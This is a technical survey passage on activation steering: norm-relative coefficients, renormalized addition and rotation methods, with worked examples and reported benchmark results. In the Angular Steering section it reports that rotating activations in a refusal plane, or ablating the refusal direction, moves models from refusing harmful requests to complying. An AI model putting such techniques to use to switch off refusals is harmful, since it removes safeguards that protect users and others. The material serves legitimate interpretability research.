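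On text filtered to resemble the training data, the modified models had a cross-entropy 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model of the same size. Longer training did not close the gap. On unfiltered text, the largest model's median cross-entropy stayed close to the original's, but it failed badly on a few unusual sequences, which raised its average to 130.

**Direct logit attribution.** Baroni and colleagues computed the frozen and recomputed values for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average absolute difference between the two by the average size of the recomputed effect. For the two parts of the worked example, this ratio would be $(1.0 + 1.33)/(1.0 + 2.67)$, or 64%. It was 49% in the original GPT-2 Small (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% in the ordinary fine-tuned copy, and zero without LayerNorm.

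The zero follows from the algebra, since a model with a constant scale gives the same result whether the scale is frozen or recomputed. The 49% shows that this choice makes a large difference in a trained model, even for single heads at the final layer. It does not mean that direct logit attribution is wrong by half as a way to divide an existing logit among components.

Attribution patching was about as accurate on GPT-2 Small with LayerNorm as without it, even though Nanda had called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for the method. Baroni and colleagues patched the residual stream before each block on 480 prompts of the kind that ends in "John gave the bag to", and compared the method's estimates with the effects of real patches. The average improvement per layer from removing LayerNorm was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

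The result is consistent with the geometry of a single normalization layer, but it suggests that other non-linear steps cause most of the error in practice. Saturated attention is a plausible candidate, given what Kramár and colleagues found. But the evidence comes from one small model and one task, and the fine-tuning that removed normalization may have made other parts of the model less linear.

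A constant scale is unsuitable for tokens with an extreme norm, and the models without LayerNorm adapted to it. The first token's norm normally rises to about 3,600 in GPT-2 Medium, but it stayed between about 300 and 500 in the version without LayerNorm. The predictions also became more confident. Baroni and colleagues examined three neurons in the last MLP block whose writes to the residual stream have a large norm but affect all logits almost equally. Replacing any of these neurons' activations with its average increased the cross-entropy in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm, as expected if the neurons work by changing the final scale. Direct logit attribution with a frozen scale would miss this function.

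These differences limit how well the modified models can stand in for the originals. A circuit in a model without LayerNorm cannot self-repair through the scale, but the original model may divide the same computation differently among its components. All four models are small by current standards and use LayerNorm rather than RMSNorm.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes another way to remove normalization from the four GPT-2 models, using a gate that gradually turns the layers off during fine-tuning. One version keeps only the final LayerNorm and reaches cross-entropies in the same range as those of Baroni and colleagues' models. In such a model, an edit to the residual stream no longer changes the scale at which later blocks receive the rest of the stream. The edit can still change the final LayerNorm's scale, which affects the logits,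 so attributions computed with that scale frozen would still differ from those computed with it updated.

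## Choosing the size of an added vector relative to the activation

A steering coefficient in raw units has a different strength relative to the activation at every layer, and often at every token. Researchers correct for this in four main ways, each of which keeps a different quantity constant. They scale the coefficient by the layer's mean norm, scale it by each token's own norm, restore the activation's original norm after adding the vector, or solve for the coefficient that brings each token to a chosen concept score.

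### Scaling by the layer's mean norm

The simplest correction is layer calibration. The researcher runs the unedited model on sample text, averages the norm at layer $\ell$ over $n$ tokens, and multiplies this average by a chosen relative strength $s$:

$$h' = h + s\,\bar{n}_\ell\,\hat{v}, \qquad \bar{n}_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert h_j^{(\ell)} \rVert$$

Every token at the layer still receives the same vector, but the vector's length is now the same fraction of the average norm across layers and models. A relative strength of 0.2 corresponds to a coefficient of about 315 for the Qwen model compared earlier and about 7 for the Llama model.

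*From Stories to Features* (2026) uses layer calibration so that a given strength is comparable across three model families. It tests 1,035 pairs of opposed features, adding the vector at every generated token with strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 at each layer in the middle third of the model. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) calculates the mean norm from 40 held-out images and adds emotion vectors only at the image tokens, with a strength of 0.5 in either direction.

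The sample used to compute the mean activation norm should resemble the tokens that the researcher will steer, because prompt tokens can have a much higher mean norm than generated ones. A single first token with a massive activation can also double the mean. Using the median, or leaving out the first few tokens, avoids this.

An informal experiment from 2026 used the same calibration with a fixed constant in front:

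$$\alpha_\ell = k\,\frac{\bar{n}_\ell}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The experimenter chose $\sqrt{d}$ because a random direction typically has an overlap of $1/\sqrt{d}$ with an activation. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, $k = 1$ gives a relative strength of only 0.016 per layer. The size of the chance overlap doesn't show how much steering changes behaviour, so $k$ still needs tuning.

The experimenter added a safety direction at layers between 40% and 90% of the depth of four instruction-tuned models and had another model judge their responses to harmful requests. At $k = 1$, the safety score rose from 89.6% to 97.3% for the Qwen model and from 98.9% to 100% for the Gemma model. At $k = 3$, all four models broke down, which the experimenter attributed to the calibration removing differences in norm between models. The test was informal and covered only four models, so it is weak evidence for a common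 threshold.

Unlike the other three methods, layer calibration adds the same vector to every token, so a researcher can store the vector as a bias in the last matrix of an MLP block and run the steered model without extra code. In Gemma 2 and its successors, the normalization layer after the block would rescale this bias, so the added vector would no longer be the same for every token.

### Scaling by each token's norm

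The second method replaces the layer's average with the norm of the activation being edited:

$$h' = h + s\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat{v}$$

Substituting $\alpha = sr$ into the concept-score formula gives

$$c' = \frac{c + s}{\sqrt{1 + 2sc + s^2}}$$

Because the norm cancels, two tokens that start with the same score also end with the same score, even if their norms differ. Adding the vector multiplies both norms by the same factor, $\sqrt{1 + 2sc + s^2}$.

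*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sets the size of the added vector relative to the activation, so that a given strength means the same thing at every layer and in all three models. The researchers tested strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They ran four methods of extracting a steering vector through the same code, so the methods differed only in the direction they added. With raw coefficients, one method could have looked better just because the tested values suited the length of its vectors.

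Layer calibration would also make steering strengths comparable between layers and models. Scaling by each token's norm adjusts for differences in norm between tokens within a layer as well. This adjustment matters little for generated tokens in most instruction-tuned models, but much more for the Llama base model.

### Restoring the norm after the addition

In the third method, which Aparin and Gaintseva call renormalized addition, the researcher adds the vector and then rescales the sum to the activation's original norm $r$:

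$$h' = r\,\frac{h + \alpha\hat{v}}{\lVert h + \alpha\hat{v} \rVert}$$

This keeps the norm constant, but the angle by which the activation turns still depends on $\alpha / r$ and the starting score. The coefficient can come from either of the previous two methods.

Rescaling a steered activation to its original norm changes how far the next block's output turns the residual stream, but not the block's input. Suppose an activation has a norm of 60 and a concept score of −0.1, and a researcher adds a vector of length 60. Without rescaling, the activation's norm grows to 80.5, so a later perpendicular output of length 30 turns it by 20.4 degrees. With rescaling, the same output turns it by 26.6 degrees, the same as without steering.

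The rescaling also shrinks the original content. In this example, the part of the activation perpendicular to the steering vector keeps its length of 59.7 under plain addition, but renormalization reduces it to 44.5. The write of length 30 is half as long as this part before renormalization and two thirds as long after it. Renormalization therefore preserves the influence of later blocks but weakens what was already in the stream, including the steering vector.

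### Solving for a target concept score

The fourth method sets a target concept score $t$, between −1 and 1, and calculates the coefficient that produces it. After the addition, the activation has a component of $rc + \alpha$ along $\hat{v}$ and a component of $r\sqrt{1-c^2}$ perpendicular to it.

An activation with concept score $t$ has a share $t$ of its norm along $\hat{v}$ and a share $\sqrt{1-t^2}$ perpendicular to it. The two parts must therefore stand in the ratio

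$$\frac{rc + \alpha}{r\sqrt{1-c^2}} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{1-t^2}}$$

Solving for $\alpha$ gives the formula that Aparin and Gaintseva derive:

$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{t\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-t^2}} - c\right)$$

The new norm follows from the perpendicular part, which the addition does not change. Its length is $r\sqrt{1-c^2}$, and it has to equal $\sqrt{1-t^2}$ times the new norm, so

$$\frac{\lVert h' \rVert}{r} = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-t^2}}$$

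For an activation that starts perpendicular to the steering vector ($c = 0$), the formulas give these values:

| Target concept score | Coefficient divided by the norm | Norm after the edit divided by the norm before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| 0.95 | 3.04 | 3.20 |

Moderate targets barely lengthen the activation, but the required coefficient grows without limit as the target approaches 1. If a token's score already exceeds the target, the coefficient is negative. For example, a token with a score of 0.6 and a target of 0.3 gets a coefficient of $-0.35r$, which reduces its norm to 0.84 of the original. A researcher who only wants to strengthen a concept can leave such tokens unedited.

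This method needs only the norm and one dot product per token. It keeps the final concept score constant but lets the norm change. Restoring the original norm afterwards would turn the edit into a rotation.

A less exact method is to use one coefficient for all tokens, set so that the average score reaches the target. Individual tokens still have different scores because their norms and starting scores differ. Aparin and Gaintseva found such coefficients by binary search and had to search a much wider range for Gemma than for the other models.

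### The four methods on two tokens

The table below shows all four methods applied to the two tokens from the earlier comparison. The first token has a norm of 60 and a concept score of −0.1, and the second has a norm of 180 and a score of 0.2, so their mean norm is 120. The first two methods use a relative strength of 0.5, renormalized addition uses a coefficient of 60, and the last method uses a target score of 0.5.

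| Method | Score, short token | Score, long token | Norm, short token | Norm, long token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.10 | 0.20 | 60 | 180 |
| Scaled by the layer's mean norm | 0.67 | 0.48 | 80.5 | 200.8 |
| Scaled by the token's own norm | 0.37 | 0.58 | 64.3 | 216.7 |
| Renormalized addition | 0.67 | 0.48 | 60 | 180 |
| Solved for a target score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 68.9 | 203.6 |

Layer calibration adds a vector of length 60 to both tokens, so it reverses the order of their scores, just as a fixed coefficient would. Renormalization restores the norms but cannot undo that reversal. Scaling by each token's norm gives vectors of lengths 30 and 90, and the token with the larger norm still scores higher. Solving for the target gives lengths of 40.5 and 65.8.

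Equal scores can be undesirable because later blocks may use the unedited scores to identify which words in a passage relate to the concept. Bringing every token to 0.5 removes that information from the steering direction. Scaling the added vector by each token's norm preserves the order of two tokens' scores at any strength below 1, provided neither score starts below the negative of that strength.

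### Taking the strength from data

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, set the coefficient from the model's own activations. They extracted a steering vector for an instruction, such as writing the answer as JSON, by comparing requests with and without it. They also recorded how far the activations extended along this vector, on average, when the instruction was present. With $\bar{z}$ for this average, the coefficient at each token is

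$$\alpha = \bar{z} - \hat{v}^{\top}h$$

After the edit, every token's component along the steering vector equals $\bar{z}$. Directional ablation is the special case $\bar{z} = 0$. If a token's component already exceeds $\bar{z}$, the coefficient is negative, which guards against overshooting.

This keeps the component constant, but not the concept score. With $\bar{z} = 60$, the two tokens in the table would receive vectors of length 66 and 24 and end with scores of 0.71 and 0.32. Stolfo and colleagues measured the average at the last token of the input but edited all positions, so the edit would barely change the direction of an activation with an unusually large norm.

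They used this formula for instructions about output format. For length instructions, they tried several fixed coefficients because length is a matter of degree. For instructions to include or avoid a word, they started from the formula and then searched nearby values on held-out examples. When the prompt omitted the format instruction, steering raised the share of responses that followed it from about 10% to about 30% across four models. This gain also depends on the choice of direction and layer, so it does not show how much the formula contributed.

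Data can also indicate a sensible range for relative strength. *FearCaut-Qwen* rejects the residual stream's norm as a unit for the coefficient because one unit would be about seven times as long as any observed contrast between fearful and neutral inputs, and would probably produce degenerate text. This is a good argument against a relative strength of 1 in that model, but not against the unit, because a strength of 0.14 or 0.15 would add a vector about as long as the observed contrast. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the difference-of-means vectors for the Qwen3 models were 0.12 to 0.27 times the residual stream's norm. Strengths in this range roughly match the differences that already occur between texts, while a strength of 0.5 or more goes well beyond them.

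### Strengths that add up over layers

The number of steered layers also affects which strengths are usable. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) adds an emotion vector after every layer, at strengths far below those used for single layers.

| Source | Norm used | Relative strengths tested | Where the vector is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Stories to Features* | Layer mean | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | One layer, generated tokens |
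| *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* | Layer mean | 0.5 in either direction | One layer, image tokens |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | Each token's norm | 0 to 1 | One layer, generated tokens |
| *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* | Residual stream norm | 0.005 to 0.05 | Every layer |

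The last range is so low because additions at every layer accumulate. Suppose that a model has 24 layers, the activation starts perpendicular to the steering vector, and the blocks add nothing to the activation. Adding the vector after every layer at a relative strength of 0.05 raises the concept score to 0.83. A single addition would need a relative strength of 1.48 to do the same. At 0.005 per layer, the score rises to only 0.12. In a real model, the blocks' outputs dilute the earlier additions, so the scores would usually be lower.

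The same calculation applies to the informal safety experiment. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, the experiment makes about 16 additions across its range of layers. Together they correspond to a single addition with a relative strength of about 0.25 at $k = 1$ and about 0.8 at $k = 3$, where the models broke down.

### What relative strength leaves uncorrected

The same relative strength turns activations by different amounts depending on their starting concept scores. At a relative strength of 0.5, an activation with a score of −0.5 turns by 30 degrees, but one with a score of 0.8 turns by only 12.1 degrees. Solving for the strength that produces a target score corrects this, but the remaining problems affect that method too.

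Massive activations make a token's norm a poor measure of its ordinary content. In the earlier example, the activation's ordinary content has a norm of 64, and one further coordinate has a value of 1,000. A steering vector scaled to half the token's norm has a norm of 501, almost eight times that of the ordinary content. If the gain of the next normalization layer then multiplies the massive coordinate by 0.06, the block's input consists almost entirely of the steering vector.

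When a few massive coordinates dominate a token's norm, the typical norm at the layer is a safer guide to the size of the added vector than the token's own norm. A researcher can also leave those coordinates out when calculating the norm, or steer only generated tokens, which avoids the extreme activations at the first tokens of the prompt.

The gain causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Relative strength compares the vector and the activation before the gain stretches or shrinks their coordinates. For one particular block, a researcher can compare them afterwards instead:

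$$s_{\text{gain}} = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert g \odot \hat{v} \rVert}{\lVert g \odot h \rVert}$$

Here $g$ is the gain of the normalization layer before that block. A coefficient that gives the right value at one block will generally give a different value at the next.

Later blocks also respond more to some directions than to others, so vectors with the same relative strength can have different effects. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, learned steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average across 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and coefficient, while random vectors of the same length raised it by about 0.001. A random vector is almost perpendicular to the activation, so it turns the activation about as far as the learned vector does, but the later blocks' response barely changes the tested behaviour.

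The same paper tests a relative strength of 0.20 at seven depths and measures how steering one behaviour changes six others. The average change was largest at about 42% of the model's depth, at 0.036, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. The same relative strength therefore had different side effects at different layers, though these figures do not measure the intended effect.

Relative strength was a better predictor of general damage. Across 56 steered settings, its rank correlation with the increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text was 0.82.

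The coefficient needed also varies by concept. *Look Before You Steer* reports that at layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, most features needed a larger coefficient than any tested, while 54 features reached the required effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) links such differences to how well a concept's direction aligns with the model's output projection. In Gemma 2 2B, for all five groups of concepts, steering was more efficient at the layer chosen by this alignment than at the middle layer.

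Researchers still have to tune the relative strength and the layer. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the effect of steering rose and then fell as relative strength increased. The researchers counted a concept as steerable if adding its vector shifted the model's output towards it relative to a control concept, adding the control's vector did the opposite, and adding random vectors did neither. When they used a relative strength of 1 at two thirds of the model's depth, the share of steerable concepts ranged from 25% to 88% across five Qwen3 models, with no clear relation to model size. When they chose the layer and strength using concepts separate from those they tested, the share ranged from 71% to 100%, and every model did best at about 80% of its depth. The second test also used a larger set of concepts, so the improvement may not come entirely from the better choice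 of layer and strength.

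## Steering by rotation instead of addition

Rotation methods are a form of norm-preserving steering, which changes an activation's direction but not its length. The researcher chooses an angle of rotation, which has a limited range, instead of the coefficient used in additive steering, which has no upper limit.

Some rotations have the same effect on the next block as an addition. Adding a steering vector moves the activation within the plane that contains both vectors, and restoring the original norm, as in renormalized addition, makes the edit a rotation in that plane. Vu and Nguyen show that such an addition turns the activation by less than 180 degrees, while directional ablation always leaves it at 90 degrees to the steering direction. On the raw residual stream, the next normalization layer cancels any difference in norm, so a method's effect on the next block depends only on which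 plane it rotates in and how far it turns each token.

### Householder Pseudo-Rotation

In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) observed that activations within a layer have roughly similar norms, and they wanted an edit that would preserve this. For each edited layer, they trained a small module to determine whether an activation needs steering and how far to rotate it.

First, a linear probe classifies the activation as desirable or undesirable. The probe is a single weight vector $w$, trained to separate activations recorded on desirable answers from those recorded on undesirable ones. It has no constant term, so its decision boundary passes through the origin. If the probe classifies the activation as desirable, the method leaves it unchanged.

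Otherwise, the method reflects the activation across the boundary:

$$\dot{h} = h - \frac{2\,w^{\top}h}{w^{\top}w}\,w$$

The reflection, known as a Householder transformation, reverses the component along $w$ and keeps everything else, so the norm stays the same.

Finally, a small neural network predicts the angle $\gamma$ by which the activation should turn. Its training target is the angle between the activation for an undesirable answer and the matching activation for a desirable one. With $\omega$ for the angle between $h$ and its reflection, the edited activation is

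$$h' = \frac{\sin\gamma}{\sin\omega}\,\dot{h} + \frac{\sin(\omega-\gamma)}{\sin\omega}\,h$$

Suppose $w$ has length 1 and an activation has a component of −3 along it and 4 perpendicular to it. The reflection has components of 3 and 4 and lies 73.7 degrees from the original. If the network predicts a rotation of 50 degrees, the edited activation has components of 1.14 and 4.87. All three vectors have a norm of 5. The reflection differs from the original only along $w$, so the rotation stays in the plane spanned by the activation and $w$, as adding a multiple of $w$ would. The method's new element is a separate angle for each token.

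Pham and Nguyen tested it on a held-out half of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They edited the five layers whose probes were most accurate. The table gives the share of questions for which the model assigned the highest likelihood to the one correct answer, with standard errors of about 2.5 percentage points. The method in the second column adds a fixed vector to the outputs of selected attention heads.

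| Model | Unsteered | Fixed vector added | Pseudo-rotation | Without the angle network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 29.6% | 33.7% | 51.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 36.4% | 39.9% | 52.3% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 54.3% | not tested | 55.0% | 53.8% |

In the last column, the method without the angle network still keeps the norm fixed, but its scores are close to those of the unsteered models, so the gain comes from the learned angle, not from preserving the norm alone. Training by itself doesn't explain the gain either. When Pham and Nguyen trained a network to predict a whole vector to add, the three models scored 33.7%, 29.3% and 50.6%. However, that network had a harder task, because it had to predict thousands of numbers instead of one angle from the same data.

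Accuracy also rose on tests of bias, ethics and toxicity, but the gains varied widely. Mistral improved from 61.6% to 73.2% on the bias questions, while Llama 2 improved only from 51.4% to 52.3% on toxicity. All the ethics scores are multiples of 1/23, which suggests a test set of 23 questions. If so, Llama 3's improvement from 47.8% to 52.2% would be one more correct answer.

### How Angular Steering chooses its plane

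Angular Steering (Vu and Nguyen, NeurIPS 2025) rotates every activation in one fixed plane, which the researcher computes in advance without training any extra modules.

The first axis of the plane is the direction of the feature, for example refusal. Vu and Nguyen compute a difference of means after each normalization layer that precedes an attention or MLP block, so a model with 28 layers provides 56 candidate directions. They select the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to the others, scale it to length 1, and call it $b_1$. They leave out the candidate near the output, where the refusal signal spikes, because they suspect a separate filtering step causes the spike.

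For the second axis, they apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the candidates, which finds the direction $p$ along which the candidates vary most. They then remove its overlap with the first axis and scale the result to length 1:

$$b_2 = \frac{p - (p^{\top}b_1)\,b_1}{\lVert p - (p^{\top}b_1)\,b_1 \rVert}$$

The rotation plane contains the feature direction and the main direction in which it drifts from layer to layer. Vu and Nguyen considered using a separate plane for each activation, spanned by that activation and the feature direction, but expected such a plane to contain other important features that the rotation would disturb. A fixed plane also takes less computation, because the researcher computes it only once.

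### Rotation to a target angle

Let $h_P$ be the part of the activation that lies in the plane:

$$h_P = \left(b_1 b_1^{\top} + b_2 b_2^{\top}\right)h$$

To steer to a target angle $\theta$, the method removes this part and replaces it with a vector of the same length that points at $\theta$:

$$h' = h - h_P + \lVert h_P \rVert\left(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2\right)$$

Rotation acts on the part of each activation that lies in a plane containing the feature direction. It turns that part to the same target angle, whatever angle it started from, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. At a target angle of 0 degrees, the rotated part points along the feature direction, and at 180 degrees it points the opposite way.

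An adaptive version applies the formula only to activations with a positive component along $b_1$. For refusal, this leaves most activations from harmless requests unedited, because their component along $b_1$ is usually negative, while activations from harmful requests usually have a positive one.

### Editing the copy that each block reads

Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation after every normalization layer that precedes an attention or MLP block. Each block receives a rotated copy of the residual stream, and the edit affects the stream only through the block's output. Because the stream itself is not rotated, the method has to repeat the rotation for every block, which makes 64 rotations per token in a 32-layer model. The method does not rotate the output of the final normalization layer, so the edit affects the unembedding's input only through the blocks' outputs.

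Keeping the norm fixed matters more at this site because no normalization layer stands between the edit and the block. Adding a vector there would lengthen the block's input. If the normalized copy has a norm of 64 and the researcher adds a perpendicular vector of the same length, the block receives an input of norm 90.5. Rotating the copy instead keeps the norm at 64.

Rotating a normalization layer's output preserves its length but can still give the block an input that the layer could never produce, because the rotation comes after the gain. Suppose a normalization layer has only two coordinates, with gains of 2 and 0.5. An activation entirely in the first coordinate leaves the layer with a length of 2.83, and one entirely in the second leaves with a length of 0.71. Rotating the first output by 90 degrees gives the block a vector of length 2.83 in the second coordinate, four times as long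 as the layer could produce there. An addition before the normalization layer can't have this effect.

### The ceiling of a fixed plane

Suppose that an activation has coordinates (3, 4) in the steering plane and a remainder of length 12 outside it. Its norm is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 + 12^2} = 13$$

The part in the plane has a length of 5. Rotating it onto the feature axis gives the coordinates (5, 0), and the remainder is still 12, so the norm is still 13. The concept score rises from $3/13$, or 0.23, to $5/13$, or 0.38. No other target angle can raise it further, because only the 5 units inside the plane can move. In general, the score after the rotation is

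$$c' = \frac{\lVert h_P \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}\cos\theta$$

The highest possible score is therefore the share of the activation's norm that lies in the plane, and this share differs between tokens. The table shows four activations of norm 13, all rotated to a target angle of 0 degrees without the mask.

| Coordinates in the plane | Remainder | Concept score before | Concept score after | Angle the activation turns |
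|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 12.0 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 19.8° |
| (3, 0) | 12.6 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0° |
| (−3, 4) | 12.0 | −0.23 | 0.38 | 40.2° |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 13.0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 3.9° |

The first two activations have the same norm and the same starting score, but the rotation moves only one of them. A single target angle therefore still gives a different strength at each token. That strength depends on how much of the activation lies in the plane, rather than on the token's norm as it does with a fixed coefficient.

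The limit on steering strength also preserves the other information in the activation. Rotation leaves the component outside the rotation plane at full length for every target angle, whereas adding a large steering vector and then normalizing shrinks everything except the steered concept.

### Results for Angular Steering

Vu and Nguyen tested rotation on six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using target angles 10 degrees apart around the full circle. Rotation moved the models between refusing and complying, with the weakest effect in Gemma 2 9B. Carefully tuned addition changed refusal about as much as rotation did. Rotating in planes computed for happiness and sadness, or for anger and calm, also changed the emotion in a model's responses.

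To check for general damage, they ran six benchmarks of 100 questions each on the adaptively steered models. In five models, accuracy stayed close to its unsteered level at all rotation angles. In Qwen2.5 3B it fell between 160 and 280 degrees, which they attribute to other features that share the plane. With 100 questions, sampling error alone can shift a score by about 5 percentage points, so small losses would go undetected. The mask may also explain part of the result, because benchmark questions are mostly harmless and the mask leaves activations with a negative refusal component unedited.

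The mask clearly improved coherence in the small models. Without it, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Although the prompts were in English, the text included stray refusal phrases in other languages, mainly Chinese in Qwen's case. Models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent at every angle even without the mask. All these edits kept the norm of the normalized copy fixed, so a fixed norm did not prevent the incoherence.

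A comparison of two planes supports the same conclusion. Vu and Nguyen repeated the adaptive rotation in the plane spanned by each activation and the feature direction, and measured the perplexity of the generated text under the unsteered model. The table shows the highest perplexity across all target angles.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane | Plane of the activation and the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
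| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.6 | 4.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.2 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 17.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 15.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 35.1 |

Both rotations preserve the norm, but the second, in the plane of the activation and the feature, often produced gibberish. This is probably because the whole activation lies in that plane, so a target angle of 0 degrees replaces all of it with the feature direction. At 90 degrees, this rotation is equivalent to directional ablation, and Vu and Nguyen found that benchmark scores returned to about their unsteered level.

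Gemma 2 9B's perplexity stayed between 2.12 and 2.25 at every rotation angle in the fixed plane. The rotation seems to have changed little in this model, which fits its weak effect on refusal. Both results would follow if only a small share of the activation lay in the plane, but Vu and Nguyen did not test this explanation.

They also rotated activations in a plane of two random directions as a control. This had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models, while Qwen2.5 3B changed erratically and often lost coherence. This is a weak control because a random plane contains very little of an activation. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the part in the plane typically has $\sqrt{2/4096}$, or 0.022, of the activation's length, so even the largest possible rotation turns the activation by only about 2.5 degrees. A stricter control would turn activations as far as rotation in the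 steering plane does, but in an unrelated direction.

A second control kept the feature direction and replaced the other axis with a random one. This made steering weaker and less smooth in most models, so the other axis contributes to the effect in those models. Steering changed little in Qwen2.5 7B. The method slows text generation by less than 4%.

### Spherical Steering

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) avoids the ceiling by rotating each activation directly towards the steering vector. This vector is the difference between the mean last-token activations for correct and incorrect answers to the same questions.

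The method divides the activation by its norm to obtain its direction $\hat{h}$ and measures its angle $\varphi$ to the steering vector:

$$\varphi = \arccos\left(\hat{v}^{\top}\hat{h}\right)$$

It then moves $\hat{h}$ through a fraction $t$ of this angle along a geodesic, the shortest path on the surface of a sphere, and multiplies by the original norm:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\hat{h} + \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\hat{v}\right)$$

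With $t = 0$ nothing changes, and with $t = 1$ the activation points exactly along the steering vector.

The activation from the earlier example has a concept score of 0.23, so it starts 76.7 degrees from the steering vector. Rotating it with $t = 0.5$ reduces the angle to 38.3 degrees and raises the score to 0.78, twice the maximum for the fixed plane. But the component perpendicular to the steering vector shrinks to 0.64 times its original length.

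Dividing one coefficient in the formula by the other gives the relative strength at which a renormalized addition would have the same result:

$$s = \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}$$

At $t = 0.5$ the relative strength is 1 for any starting angle, because adding a steering vector as long as the activation halves the angle between the two. If the activation is perpendicular to the steering vector, the relative strength is 0.41 at $t = 0.25$ and 2.41 at $t = 0.75$. Spherical Steering therefore differs from addition mainly in how it distributes strength among tokens and in how keeping the norm unchanged affects later layers.

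### The confidence gate

You and colleagues do not use the same fraction for every token. Their gate compares how closely an activation points towards the steering vector and towards its opposite, using a formula from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a probability distribution for directions. Because the two directions are exact opposites, their formula simplifies to

$$\delta = -\tanh(\kappa c)$$

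where $c$ is the concept score and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the gate reacts. The value $\delta$ is close to 1 for an activation that points well away from the steering vector and close to −1 for one that points towards it. The gate leaves the activation alone if $\delta$ is at or below a threshold $\beta$. Otherwise, with $t_{\max}$ for the largest fraction allowed, it sets

$$t = t_{\max}\,\frac{\delta - \beta}{1 - \beta}$$

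Suppose $\kappa = 20$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $t_{\max} = 0.8$. A token with a score of −0.05 gets $\delta = 0.76$ and $t = 0.53$, and its score rises to 0.72. A token with a score of 0.05 gets no steering and stays at 0.05. The gate can therefore reverse the order of two tokens with similar scores. A constant fraction without the gate would preserve their order, because it shrinks every angle by the same proportion.

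### Results for Spherical Steering

You et al. tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The table shows the Llama model's accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The addition method uses the averaged steering vector of Rimsky et al., tuned on the same data.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Addition | Spherical Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 34.2% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
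| COPA (causes and effects) | 83.0% | 84.0% | 95.0% |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 74.7% | 79.0% | 89.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.6% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 50.8% | 51.9% | 52.7% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 80.1% | 82.4% | 82.9% |

The gains are large on the first three benchmarks and small on the others. Rotation raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 48.7%, compared with 40.2% for addition.

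Multiple-choice accuracy is weak evidence about the text a steered model writes, so You et al. also had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B write its own answers to the TruthfulQA questions while they raised $t_{\max}$ at one layer. Two judge models rated whether the answers were true and whether they were informative.

| Largest fraction $t_{\max}$ | Multiple-choice accuracy | True answers | Informative answers | Product of the two shares |
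|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2% |
| 0.4 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 96.5% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% | 54.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 93.6% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

At full strength, almost all answers were true but few were useful. Keeping the norm fixed at every strength did not prevent this. Multiple-choice accuracy kept rising with strength, so a researcher who tuned the method on that measure alone would choose a setting at which few written answers are useful.

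The gate helped limit this damage. In Qwen, the quality of free answers fell sharply without the gate once $t_{\max}$ exceeded 0.6, but stayed stable up to 1.0 with a gate threshold of 0.3. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steering more layers also helped at first. The product of the two shares rose from 52.2% with one layer to 74.4% with three, then fell to 70.1% with five.

You et al. offer a further argument for leaving the norm alone. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average norm differed by less than 1% between true and false answers at every layer, so the norm contains little information about truthfulness. This is a reason not to steer by changing the norm, but it doesn't show that a changed norm does harm.

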